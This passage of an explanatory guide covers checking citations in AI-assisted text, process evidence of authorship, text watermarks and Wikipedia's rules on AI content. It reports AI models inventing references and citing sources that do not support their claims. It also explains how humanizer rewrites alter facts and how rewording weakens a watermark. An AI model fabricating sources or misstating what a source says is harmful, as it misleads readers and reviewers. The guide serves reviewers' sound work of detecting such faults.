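3. Does it support this sentence?
4. Does any sentence conclude more than its sources do?

If a citation fails one step, she can skip the rest. But she shouldn't stop just because it passes the first two, since citations in AI text usually do. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. The table shows results for the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

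| Check | Citations that passed, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| The link opens | 94–100% |
| The page is about the same topic as the sentence | 81–96% |
| The page supports the sentence | 39–77% |

An AI judge scored the last two rows and counted doubtful cases as failures, so the last row may be somewhat too low. Newer models may also do better. But when Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while over 92% of the links still worked. A long list of working links is therefore poor evidence that a report is accurate.

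### Does the source exist?

Language models still invent references when people ask for them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 24,518 responses. In 55% of them, a search of bibliographic databases didn't find the title. Another 12% gave a real title, but none of the identifiers supplied with it led to that paper. Only 31% gave a real title with a working identifier, and the list of authors was right in only about half of these.

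People also get years wrong and misspell authors' names, so such errors don't prove that a reference is invented. The software in *CiteCheck* (2026) therefore finds the closest real publication and scores the match from 0 to 10. A mid-range score suggests that the work exists but that some of its details are wrong.

Software that checks citations can save a referee a lot of time. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that published papers often have 30 to more than 100 citations. It presents a tool that leaves about 5 to 10 of them to check by hand. Many of those turn out to be real, such as early versions of papers that databases list inconsistently.

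Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real works much less well. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models that could search the web judged 100 references, half of them invalid. They were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best model was right 56% of the time. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Under Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, editors remove an invented reference together with the content that relied on it.

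### Does it concern the subject?

The German and French works in 林's example, the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, would have passed the first check but failed this one. A reviewer could have found this out without reading either language, because scientific names are the same in German, French and English. She could search both works for "Estola", and then for any older names of the species in case the works predate the current name.

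A citation can give a precise page number even if nobody checked the source. For example, an AI-translated draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a particular page for the family's origin. Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup checked the page and found that it didn't mention the family, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. Another article in the same translation project, on the 1879 French Senate election, had gained whole paragraphs with unrelated sources.

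### Does it support this sentence?

Wiki Education's staff expected to find invented sources in the 178 articles that Pangram had flagged. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the articles had any, but more than two-thirds failed verification. A reviewer who checked only whether the sources existed would have passed the other 93%.

A claim fails verification when nobody can tell from the cited source whether it is true, so a claim that fails may still be true. Because the staff checked only flagged articles, their review gives no failure rate for articles that people wrote unaided.

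Human writing can often fail this check too. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's newspaper, quotes a comparison by the developers of WikiCrow, an AI system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Experts graded 375 statements without knowing where they came from. In the Wikipedia articles, 24.9% of the statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 13.5% in WikiCrow's. A few failed citations are therefore weak evidence of AI authorship. But in most of Wiki Education's flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

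One reason for such failures is that a model may cite a source it did not take the statement from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss on a model that looks up documents before answering. They found that attaching a citation was separable from drawing the statement from the cited passage.

To check support properly, a reviewer has to split the sentence into its separate claims. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a researcher at the foundation that runs Wikipedia does this with a sentence about the band Soundgarden. According to the sentence, it was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The source would have to confirm four things:

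- Soundgarden signed with A&M.
- It did so in 1989.
- A&M was a major label.
- Few grunge bands had signed to a major label before.

A source could confirm the contract and the year without mentioning any other grunge band. The first 50 or so sentences in the researcher's sample had an average of 4.5 such parts each. All the sentences came from people with fewer than ten edits, whether or not they had used AI. The sources fully supported about 30% of the sentences, partly supported 25% and didn't support another 25%. The remaining sentences had sources that were in other languages or wouldn't open properly.

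Numbers need particular care, because a number can appear in a source but measure something else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of these errors. A reviewer who searches the Ostrey county survey for "1911" should likewise check that it is the year this bridge opened.

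### Does any sentence conclude more than its sources do?

The last check takes longest because the reviewer needs all the sources for a passage at once. The reviewer can look for words that rank, generalise or connect, such as "first", "most", "because" and "reflects", and check which source contains that claim.

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing quotes the article on Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines. After a sentence on how Spanish rule changed the spelling of the town's name, the article stated that this "highlights the enduring legacy of the community's resistance". The archives the article mentions might confirm the spelling, but the conclusion about resistance would need a source in which a historian draws it.

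A cautious sentence can also claim more than its source supports. One newcomer wrote on Wikipedia that future missions "may use" fungus-based paints to protect spacecraft from radiation. The cited article discussed such paints in connection with space travel, but the researcher at the foundation found nothing in it about future missions and marked the claim as unsupported.

People who know their sources also overstate them. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a check of 15 claims in its own first draft. The draft's author had read the cited papers and wrote carefully, without a deadline. Five claims still failed, one because a source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. Fifteen claims are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that reviewers should apply this check to careful human drafts too.

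### What a rewrite repairs, hides and breaks

A model can repair a fault if the text, a source or a database contains the information needed to fix it. It can correct grammar, cut repetition and tone down praise. Tools such as the one in *citecheck* (2026) can correct a reference's details by looking them up. A model that can read the source can also narrow a conclusion to fit the evidence.

An AI model without access to the source can only reword a claim, and a smooth rewrite makes any remaining fault harder to see. For example, when a fluent sentence combines facts from two sources, the reader no longer notices where one source ends and the other begins. The rewrite may also replace an exact claim, which the reviewer could have looked up, with a vague one that is hard to test.

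A rewrite can also change or drop correct facts. *Humanized but Still True?*, the November 2026 audit of humanizers, compared 33 AI-written essays, emails, news articles and similar texts with rewrites by 11 commercial tools. A program listed each original's numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted phrases of three words or more, then looked for them in the rewrite. Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one such detail. Depending on the tool, 35 to 65% of those 20 texts had at least one detail changed or dropped. In an earlier round with other texts, the range was 19 to 50%.

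Quoted phrases inflate these figures. The program accepted a quotation only if it reappeared word for word, so even changing "did not" to "didn't" counted as an alteration. Only 6 of the 15 quoted phrases were statements by named people. The others included sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion and placeholders in a cover-letter template, which a tool can reword without making anything false. When the audit counted only numbers and names, the share of documents altered ranged from 11 to 58% across the 11 tools, and was at least 20% for 10 of them.

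The audit also tested an open model, in four versions, on passages from US government agencies.

| What changed or disappeared | Commercial tools | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Any detail, share of documents | 35–65% | 12–19% |
| A number or name, share of documents | 11–58% | 6–11% |
| Numbers | 4–23% | 2–3% |
| Names | 0–35% | 0.3–1.1% |
| Quoted phrases | 73–100% | 67–78% |

The open model did better than the commercial tools on numbers and names, even though its passages had about seven of them each, compared with four in the commercial tools' texts. This comparison is rough because the two groups rewrote different kinds of text. The open model did poorly on quotations, even though its instructions required it to leave them unchanged. These changes mattered more because 13 of the 18 quoted phrases were statements by named people. A reviewer who suspects a rewrite should therefore compare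 the quotations with their sources first.

In the audit, tools that were better at passing as human tended to alter more facts, but the trade-off was not reliable (a correlation of −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08). The two tools that detectors recognised most easily still altered details in about half of the documents. A reviewer can therefore infer little from a detector's verdict about whether a rewrite kept the facts intact.

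The program made errors. In a second validation, an AI auditor agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations the program had flagged and found two others that the program had missed. No human checked the results. The program also didn't check what a number referred to. When "rest 2–3 days before the event" became "take it easy the day before", it recorded no change because there was another 2 elsewhere in the text. Since AI had written the original texts, a number that stayed the same in the rewrite could have been wrong from the start.

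The audit also tested whether five systems could tell the open model's rewrites from human texts with the same content. A general-purpose AI model, simply asked who had produced each text, reached an AUROC of 0.864, while the other four systems, all detectors, reached 0.65 to 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5, the general-purpose model classified 80% of the rewrites as AI, but also 24% of the human originals. At those rates, if AI wrote one in six of the drafts a reviewer receives, only 40% of the drafts the model flagged would be AI-written. The model's lead may not extend to other texts, since two of the detectors did about as well as it did in a small pilot with commercial tools' rewrites.

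### How many citations to check

Few reviewers can check every citation in a long text, so most have to choose a sample. If a share *p* of the citations is bad, the chance of finding at least one bad citation among 20 chosen at random is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. If 10% are bad, for example, the chance is 88%.

| Share of citations that are bad | Chance of finding at least one among 20 | Citations to check for a 95% chance |
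|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |

These figures assume a text with many more than 20 citations and a reviewer who recognises every bad one. In a shorter text, 20 citations are a larger share of the total. If 3 of 30 are bad, checking 20 finds at least one 97% of the time.

Much smaller samples are enough to identify the worst texts. If two-thirds of the citations are bad, checking three of them finds at least one bad citation 96% of the time. A reviewer can begin with three and continue only if all three are good. A clean sample of 20 is reassuring but doesn't prove that the rest are good, since a text with 14% bad citations would still yield a clean sample about 5% of the time.

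The sample should include citations that don't look suspicious, because a rewrite may have removed what made them look suspicious. Anne drew's *Veracity*, a tool for reviewers of Wikipedia's best articles, picks citations evenly from the article's beginning, middle and end and shows the text that each one should support.

When a rewritten text comes back, the reviewer should check citations she has not checked before. Suppose 6 of a text's 60 citations are bad, and she checks 20, finds 2 bad ones and reports them. The submitter has a model fix those 2 and sends the text back. If she checks the same 20 again, she will find nothing wrong, although 4 bad citations remain. If she picks 20 at random from the other 40, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 4. She should also ask the submitter to recheck every citation, because if 2 of the first 20 were bad, about 4 of the other 40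 probably are too.

### The cost of checking and the cost of another rewrite

If each citation takes ten minutes to find and read, checking 20 takes more than three hours. Wiki Education's review took a month. Another rewrite costs almost nothing. The whole humanizer audit, including 368 rewrites by the open model and the detector runs on them, cost about $0.65, less than a fifth of a cent per rewrite.

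A staff member writes on Wikimedia Phabricator that checking references is one of the slower parts of reviewing on Wikipedia, especially for new articles, where one reviewer may have to compare many sources with many claims. This is an impression, not a measurement. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that the same imbalance between reviewers and the amount they have to check came up when Wikipedia's editors adopted a faster way to delete AI-generated articles.

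A reviewer who repeats the full check after every revision will run out of time long before the submitter does. She can limit the work by returning the text as soon as a few citations fail. She will also have much less to search for if the rules require the submitter to provide the source passage that supports each claim.

### AI tools that check citations

Software can also check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. In *AI Source Verification*, the Wikipedia editor Alaexis offers a tool that does this with a language model. By Alaexis's own figures, it catches about 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Alaexis found a real problem in roughly one of every 20 to 50 references, so most of the tool's flags are false alarms. The table uses 15% as the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of good citations wrongly flagged.

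| Share of citations that are bad | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 20% |
| Two-thirds | 90% |

The tool can still save time. In a text with 100 citations, 5 of them bad, it would flag about 18. The reviewer would open those 18 sources instead of 100, find three or four of the bad citations and miss one or two. Its verdicts still need checking by hand, and 林 reports that Lebleu also says the tool makes mistakes.

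The software also needs a source it can open. In the Wikimedia trial, it couldn't evaluate almost half of the newly added citations, because they had no web address, the site blocked the software or the text was behind a paywall. Books are a common example, so the software helps least with the sources that take a reviewer longest to find.

Checkers can disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. Sentences that mix several claims are one likely cause. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) adds that a sentence may approach the subject from a different angle than the source, or contain details that the source was never meant to support.

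Checkers seem to do better when they have an exact quotation to judge. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to support medical claims with word-for-word quotes. An AI judge agreed with each of two human annotators (0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most quotes supported at least part of the claim, but the models were much worse at finding quotes that supported all of it.

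A checker can also be much more reliable when it approves a claim than when it doesn't. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict checker that doesn't use a language model. Of the 85 numerical claims it approved, human annotators could trace 78 to the right source, but they could also trace more than half of the claims it did not approve. A language model given the same evidence approved more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. A reviewer could accept the strict checker's approvals with some confidence, but should look up the remaining claims before calling any of them wrong.

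The project that produced the La Bourdonnaye translation now has a second language model compare each draft with the original. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that early findings were promising, but acknowledged that using AI to check AI can fail at very high rates in some contexts. He said the second model supplements human review rather than replacing it. Submitters can also use such tools. If they keep rewording whatever a checker flags, a reviewer who runs the same checker will see fewer flags, whether or not the sources support the new wording.

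### A text that passes every check

Some rewritten texts will pass all four checks: every source exists, every source concerns the subject, each sentence has support, and no conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The review is then complete, even if AI wrote every word. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* gives the example of a researcher who runs a valid experiment, has a model turn her notes into prose and checks the result for accuracy. Using a model for the wording does not affect whether the science is valid.

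The four checks can't show that an experiment took place or that a text includes everything important, but referees face both problems with human authors too. The only question particular to AI is who or what wrote the text. Readers of an encyclopedia may not need to know that if the article is accurate, but a teacher needs to know who wrote an essay even if its citations are perfect, because the essay is supposed to show what the student can do.

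## What drafts, writing records and watermarks can show

A teacher who needs to know who wrote an essay can ask for drafts, version histories and typing logs. These are process evidence, or evidence of how someone made a text. Some models also leave a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in their choice of words. How much any of this evidence helps an honest writer depends on how easily someone who used AI could produce the same thing.

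### Drafts and notes

In November 2026 the literary agent Sara O'Keefe dropped the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after a British publisher ran the manuscript of *Wild Horse Country* through the detector Pangram, which indicated AI generation. Mertens had shown O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through two other detectors, and both classified them as human. She told colleagues in a letter, which Kathleen Schmidt reprinted, that there was now "a significant question-mark over the novel". She suspended all deals and said she would unwind those already agreed. These reportedly included a two-book deal in Germany, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software.

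Mertens denies using AI to write the book and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote it herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. She told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools, but no language model for her prose. Minor AI corrections can set off a detector, as they did for more than half the essays in Rajendhran and colleagues' comparison. O'Keefe's letter doesn't show whether that happened with her book.

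*Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) argues that the drafts could not have cleared her. A novelist who is stuck can give a chatbot all their notes and drafts, then ask it over several conversations to fix a plot hole or develop a better ending. Good notes make the chatbot more useful. A writer who relied on AI throughout revision may therefore have as many drafts as one who never used it.

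Repeated AI rewriting produces drafts as a by-product. The submitter who started with a generated paragraph about the Ostrey footbridge ends up with four dated versions, each written in response to a real objection to the previous one. Someone who revised by hand would have much the same set of drafts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of honest novelists and 60% of those who used AI heavily could produce a thick file of drafts. Producing the file would then multiply the odds of heavy AI use by 60/90, or two-thirds. If a detector's result had put the probability of heavy AI use at 80%, the drafts would lower it to 73%. Drafts can therefore be evidence of honest authorship without being strong enough to clear the writer.

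The content of the drafts can matter more than their number. If a disputed passage appears in a copy that an editor received in 2019, a modern chatbot didn't write it. With a newer text, a reviewer can trace a flagged passage back through the versions. If it grew from a clumsy sentence through small changes, that looks like hand revision. A passage that first appears complete in the eighth draft gives the reviewer something specific to ask about, though the writer may have worked it out elsewhere.

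Copies that other people hold are also harder to fake afterwards. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that the crime novelist Jerry Falade offered dated WhatsApp messages, along with time-stamped drafts and notes, when his agents withdrew his debut in July 2026. Messages to friends are good evidence that he was developing a story on certain dates, but weaker evidence about who chose the words of the finished book. He still lost a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million.

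Drafts can count against a writer too. Friedman recounts that the Canadian publisher Les Éditions du Boréal dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his manuscript. An outside analysis had found traces of AI in the metadata of certain files, the information that software stores alongside a text. But Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal could not establish exactly how AI was used and thought there might never be a definitive answer. Such a trace may show that a file passed through an AI tool, but not whether the tool wrote a chapter or corrected its punctuation.

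People who overwrite a single file or throw their notes away have the most trouble when asked for drafts. Friedman doubts that writers benefit from creating a record they wouldn't ordinarily have. But keeping old versions takes little effort, and a reviewer who wants to know what changed between two submissions will need them anyway.

### Version history and typing logs

A version history is a word processor's record of the changes to a document and when they were made. It shows more than a folder of finished drafts, because a reviewer can see whether a section was written over an afternoon or added all at once. A typing log is more detailed and records individual key presses, including deletions, and the pauses between them.

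If a writing log shows 600 words appearing in one second, the writer pasted them, but the log doesn't show where they came from. They could have come from a chatbot or from the writer's own draft in another program. Repeated AI rewriting may leave a clearer pattern, in which the whole text changes at once a few minutes after each set of comments. That pattern is a good reason to ask the writer what happened, but a writer who revises offline and pastes in the result will leave the same pattern.

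Version history can also reveal human work that a detector misses. *Articles of Faith* (Avis, 2026) describes a 177-word tribute to the music presenter Molly Meldrum, issued by the Australian politician Jess Wilson. Pangram rated it 100% AI. Wilson's party said it had used AI to help with research and drafting, and that a staff member had then checked and edited the statement, adding Meldrum's years on a television programme. Anyone could confirm that edit from a saved first draft, but not from a score for the finished text.

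Several companies now sell software that records authorship. Ifeng's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the magazine *WIRED*, names five such tools, including Workings and Human Ink. The tools record typing and revisions, and some register a hash with a date. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different code. A dated hash therefore proves that this exact file existed by that date, but not who wrote it.

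None of these tools can rule out AI. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told *WIRED* that a person can type out AI text word for word, or use a program that imitates typing. His company sells a rival kind of evidence, but the objection holds because a typing log records keystrokes, not where the words came from. Many honest writers also have incomplete records because they move between documents or dictate ideas into a phone.

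Other people can also make changes to a text that the author's writing record doesn't capture. Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after an outcry over AI use, and Pangram put the AI share of its text at 78%. Ballard denies writing with AI and says an editor made AI-assisted changes to the self-published version. A log of Ballard's typing could not settle who is right, but a shared document that records each person's changes separately might help to do so.

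A full typing log is intrusive because it records the sentences the writer deleted, when she worked and every interruption. People who dictate because of a disability, or who write first drafts by hand, may have little to show even if they agree to be recorded. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, opposes making authors prove that they wrote their own work.

Reviewers should give almost no weight to a missing writing record. Suppose 30% of honest writers and 20% of AI users could produce a complete record. A missing one would then multiply the odds of AI authorship by 80/70, because 80% of AI users and 70% of honest writers would lack it. An editor who initially put the probability of AI authorship at 17% would raise it to 19%.

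### Editing behaviour, paste warnings and filters

Website operators can observe how text arrives without asking the writer for anything. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, become suspicious when an account posts five long articles in five minutes. If each article has 3,000 words, that is 3,000 words a minute, which is too fast for someone composing on the spot, but the contributor could have spent months writing the articles offline and then posted them together. Checking the account's other edits helps to separate such cases from suspicious ones. 林 reports that tools such as WikiBlame can show which account added a given passage, and editors who can't resolve a case can take it to a public noticeboard.

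Wikipedia also has automated edit filters, which compare each edit with preset conditions and log the matches. A filter for possible AI text began running in December 2025, and one for citations that may come from AI started on September 16, 2026.

Eight days later, English Wikipedia switched on a warning for people who paste text from a chatbot. Other language editions followed on October 8. The warning was developed from an older one that asks newer editors whether they wrote the text they are pasting. Wikimedia's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Paste Check* says the older warning was meant to reduce edits that volunteers have to undo for copyright reasons.

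The chatbot version of Paste Check works because popular chatbots attach metadata to text copied from them. If the editing software recognises the metadata, it shows a message before the user publishes. Wikimedia's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check* gives the check two purposes: to tell well-meaning newcomers which policies apply, and to help experienced editors find edits that need reviewing for false claims and invented references. The developers expected the check to miss some pasted text because the metadata keeps changing.

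A warning of this kind is good evidence that text was copied from a chatbot, and much better than a list of stock phrases. It doesn't show that the chatbot wrote the text. An editor might have pasted in her own paragraph, asked for corrections and copied it back, which English Wikipedia permits within limits. Its rules also make an exception for translating full articles, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The absence of a warning proves even less, since retyped text and text from another program have no such metadata.

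The warning will often reach those who struggle most with the language. One commenter on the Wikimedia page wrote that a decent amount of AI use on English Wikipedia comes from people who aren't confident enough to write English without help, and suggested that the message could point them to a Wikipedia in their own language.

### Asking the author

A reviewer can also ask the writer how she made the text, or ask her to explain and defend it. 林 reports that Wikipedia's cleanup guide recommends first talking to a suspected AI user and explaining the rules. Friedman imagines an agent who tells a writer that AI seems to have been involved and asks how she used it. This question invites a fuller answer than "Did you use AI?", to which a writer who accepted a few grammar corrections could honestly answer yes or no.

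A denial alone proves little, because people hiding AI use will also deny it. When O'Keefe took Mertens on, she asked her about AI, and Mertens said categorically that she hadn't used it. That answer no longer reassured O'Keefe once the Pangram result arrived. Falade's agency questioned him about AI during submission and later said that parts of his account had changed. His agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency could no longer substantiate what it had been told. SmarterArticles points out that nobody in the affair had said a machine wrote the book. A changed account is a reason for doubt, but honest people also remember details late or misunderstand what counts as AI use.

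Questions about the text itself test whether the writer understands it. Suppose 90% of students who wrote their own essays can explain the argument in a ten-minute conversation, and 50% of those who submitted AI essays can. If a teacher starts with a 17% probability that AI wrote the essay, a good conversation lowers it to 10% and a bad one raises it to 50%, so neither result settles who wrote it.

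Repeated rewriting probably makes the conversation less informative. After five rounds of comments on an essay, a student has read objections to its argument and seen the answers, so she may be able to defend it well. If 80% of such students can explain their essays, a student's failure to explain hers raises the probability only to 29%.

Oral questioning also takes time and is hard on people who are nervous or who write the language better than they speak it. A shy student may freeze when asked about an argument she spent weeks on. Grading the spoken answers avoids part of the difficulty, because what the student knows then matters more than who worded the essay.

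### How a watermark works

A text watermark doesn't depend on anything the writer keeps or remembers. In a well-known design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model's provider holds a secret key, and the method has four steps:

1. Before the model picks a word, a program combines the key with the previous word and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red. Each previous word gives a different division.
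2. The program raises the probability of the green words slightly.
3. The model picks a word as usual and moves on to the next one.
4. Later, someone with the key works out the same divisions for a finished text and counts its green words.

Suppose four words would fit equally well at some point, at 25% each, and two of them are green. If the program doubles the weight of the green words, the chance that the model picks one rises from 50% to 67%. A reader notices nothing, because all four words were suitable. (Real systems divide text into tokens, which can be parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

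In a text written without the key, about half the words are green by chance. A 200-word text would have 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A marked text might have 130, which is more than four standard deviations above the average. An unmarked text would have at least that many less than once in 50,000 times. Unlike a detector trained on examples, the test is no less fair to someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, because the key is unrelated to style.

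Rewording weakens the signal because each division depends on the previous word. Replacing one word removes the mark from that word and from the next, whose division changes. The table assumes that 65% of surviving marked words are green and that replaced words are green half the time.

| Share of the marked words that survive | Green words in 200 | How often an unmarked text would have as many |
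|---|---|---|
| 100% | 130 | less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 70% | 121 | about 1 in 500 |
| 40% | 112 | about 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 103 | more than 1 in 3 |

A longer text can make up for some of this. At the rate in the third row, a 2,000-word text would have 1,120 green words, which an unmarked text would reach less than once in 10 million times. If the chatbot that marked the text also rewrites it, it marks the new wording too, so the signal can last through any number of rounds.

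Short factual text carries very little of the watermark signal. When a sentence has to give the year 1911, the model has no other good choice, so a small bonus for green words changes nothing. The reviewer's corrections to the Ostrey paragraph cut the sentences in which the model had the most freedom to choose words, leaving two sentences with 23 words in total. Even if 15 of those were green, about one in ten unmarked texts of the same length would have at least as many.

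A strong watermark is good evidence that a marked model chose many of the words. It doesn't show whether the model wrote the text or only polished it, since a person who has a chatbot smooth her own draft may also end up with a marked text. Someone who worked out enough of the secret divisions could forge the mark to discredit another writer. A missing watermark doesn't rule out AI use, because the text may come from an unmarked model or have lost its mark in revision.

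### Who marks text and what the law requires

Google has used SynthID to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. SynthID compares candidate words over several rounds, using scores set by a secret key, instead of giving green words a fixed bonus. The test still checks for more high-scoring words than chance would give. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark and was still considering whether to release it. One concern was that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. A teacher can't test for either company's watermark without the company's key or a detector that uses it.

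Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The duty covers systems that came onto the EU market from August 2, 2026. The European Commission had proposed extra time for older systems, so anyone who relies on the duty for an older chatbot should check the Act's current text. The Act doesn't require a watermark in the words themselves. Metadata is another recognised technique, but it usually disappears when someone copies plain text into a new document.

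The Act also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Text that a person drafted and a tool corrected may therefore lawfully have no mark. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text. They require hidden labels in file metadata and, in many cases, visible labels. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not text.

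These laws place the duty to mark mainly on companies. None of them gives a referee a reliable way to test a paragraph that several programs and a person have revised. Some laws also require people to disclose AI use, which is a separate duty.

### Which evidence can clear an honest writer

The surest way to clear a writer of suspicion is to watch her write. An essay written under supervision leaves little to investigate, but it can't show how she wrote the one she handed in last month. Other kinds of evidence differ in whether they can help the writer or her accuser.

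| Evidence | Can it help to clear an honest writer? | What can it show against a writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | Somewhat, and strongly if someone else holds an old copy of the disputed passage | Traces of AI in an early file |
| Version history or typing log | Yes, if it shows the text growing through small changes, but not conclusively | Large sections that arrived at once |
| Posting speed | Hardly | More text than anyone could write in the time |
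| Paste warning | No | Text copied from a chatbot, which may only have corrected it |
| Conversation | Somewhat | Poor understanding or a changed account |
| Watermark | No | A marked model chose many of the words |

A writer's best protection is a set of records that different people or programs made independently. A version history, an email of an early chapter to a friend and a good conversation about the plot are each easy to explain away, but faking all of them consistently would take some effort. A reviewer should still read them as evidence about particular passages, since they can't prove that no chatbot ever suggested a sentence.

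Whether a model wrote parts of *Wild Horse Country* is a question of fact, and Mertens knows the answer. But a publisher with one detector score and a writer with eleven drafts may both be unable to prove the answer to anyone else. Avis goes slightly too far in saying that an accusation is no longer a question of fact when it rests only on a detector's score and the writer has no way to disprove it.

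## How to write rules for AI text that cannot be detected

A publisher that can't prove whether a model wrote parts of a novel still has to decide whether to sell it. How much it has to prove depends on its rules. An origin rule forbids or limits text because AI wrote it, so someone has to show that AI did. A content rule judges a text by its faults, whoever or whatever wrote it, so a reviewer needs only the text and its sources. Repeated rewriting removes much of the evidence of authorship, but a reviewer can still check the text against its sources.

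### What the rule is for

Organisations restrict AI text for different reasons. An encyclopedia needs accurate articles, and a university needs to know what its students can do. A preprint server, which publishes papers before peer review, may receive more than its moderators can read. Others want text written by people, even if a machine could write it equally well.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*, Pangram's Max Spero puts the last of these aims as a question: "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?" His objection would apply even if every fact in the newsletter were correct.

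To find out which aim matters most, a rule-maker can ask whether the organisation would publish an AI-written text that has no faults. If it would, a content rule is enough. If not, the organisation needs an origin rule or some way to watch people write.

Supporters of the same rule may have different reasons for it. English Wikipedia justifies its ban on AI-written article text on grounds of accuracy, saying that such text often violates the site's content policies. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content, and hopes readers will come to see the advantages. The headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) gives the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". If a model wrote the two plain sentences about the Ostrey footbridge, an editor who cares only about accuracy has no reason to remove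 them, but one who wants a human-written encyclopedia does.

### Wikipedia's rule for obvious cases

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to skip the discussion for some AI-generated pages, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. The rule applies to pages that still contain a chatbot's remarks to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and to pages with invented or irrelevant references. As an example of an irrelevant reference, 404 Media gives beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

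A leftover chatbot remark is strong evidence that AI wrote the page and that nobody proofread it. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* described the rule as originally covering pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that presumably had no reasonable human review. The rule's title was "LLM-generated pages without human review" in November 2025 and "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" by October 2026. The later title puts more weight on whether AI wrote the page.

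According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, even a high detector score doesn't count under this rule. A score can't show whether anyone checked the references.

The signs that count under the rule are easy to remove. A submitter who rereads the page once will delete the chatbot's greeting, and a reviewer who reports an invented reference tells the submitter what to replace. The rule therefore catches careless submissions and misses most rewritten ones. Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup called the rule a "band-aid" at the time, because less obvious AI articles could stay up for a week while editors discussed them.

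### The ban of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 to adopt a much wider rule. The guideline on writing articles with large language models now forbids using a model to generate or rewrite article content, in both new and existing articles.

Workload was part of the reason. 404 Media quotes the complaint that "editors were being overwhelmed" by administrative reports about language models. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an AI agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than even a person using a model.

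The ban has two exceptions. Translations from other language editions are allowed if they follow separate guidance. Editors may also have a model suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some after review, if the model adds no content. The guideline first called these changes "refinements", but within a week Boing Boing quoted the wording as "basic copyedits".

Under the new wording, a submitter who has a model polish her own paragraph through five rounds of comments could call the result a refinement, but hardly a basic copyedit. A model can also change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it, which the guideline gives as a reason for caution. Editors would need the submitter's first draft to tell how much the model rewrote.

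The guideline also doesn't allow sanctions based on style alone, so it advises editors to consider whether the text complies with the content policies and what else the person has recently added. An editor accused of using AI can therefore answer part of the accusation by showing that her sources support her text.

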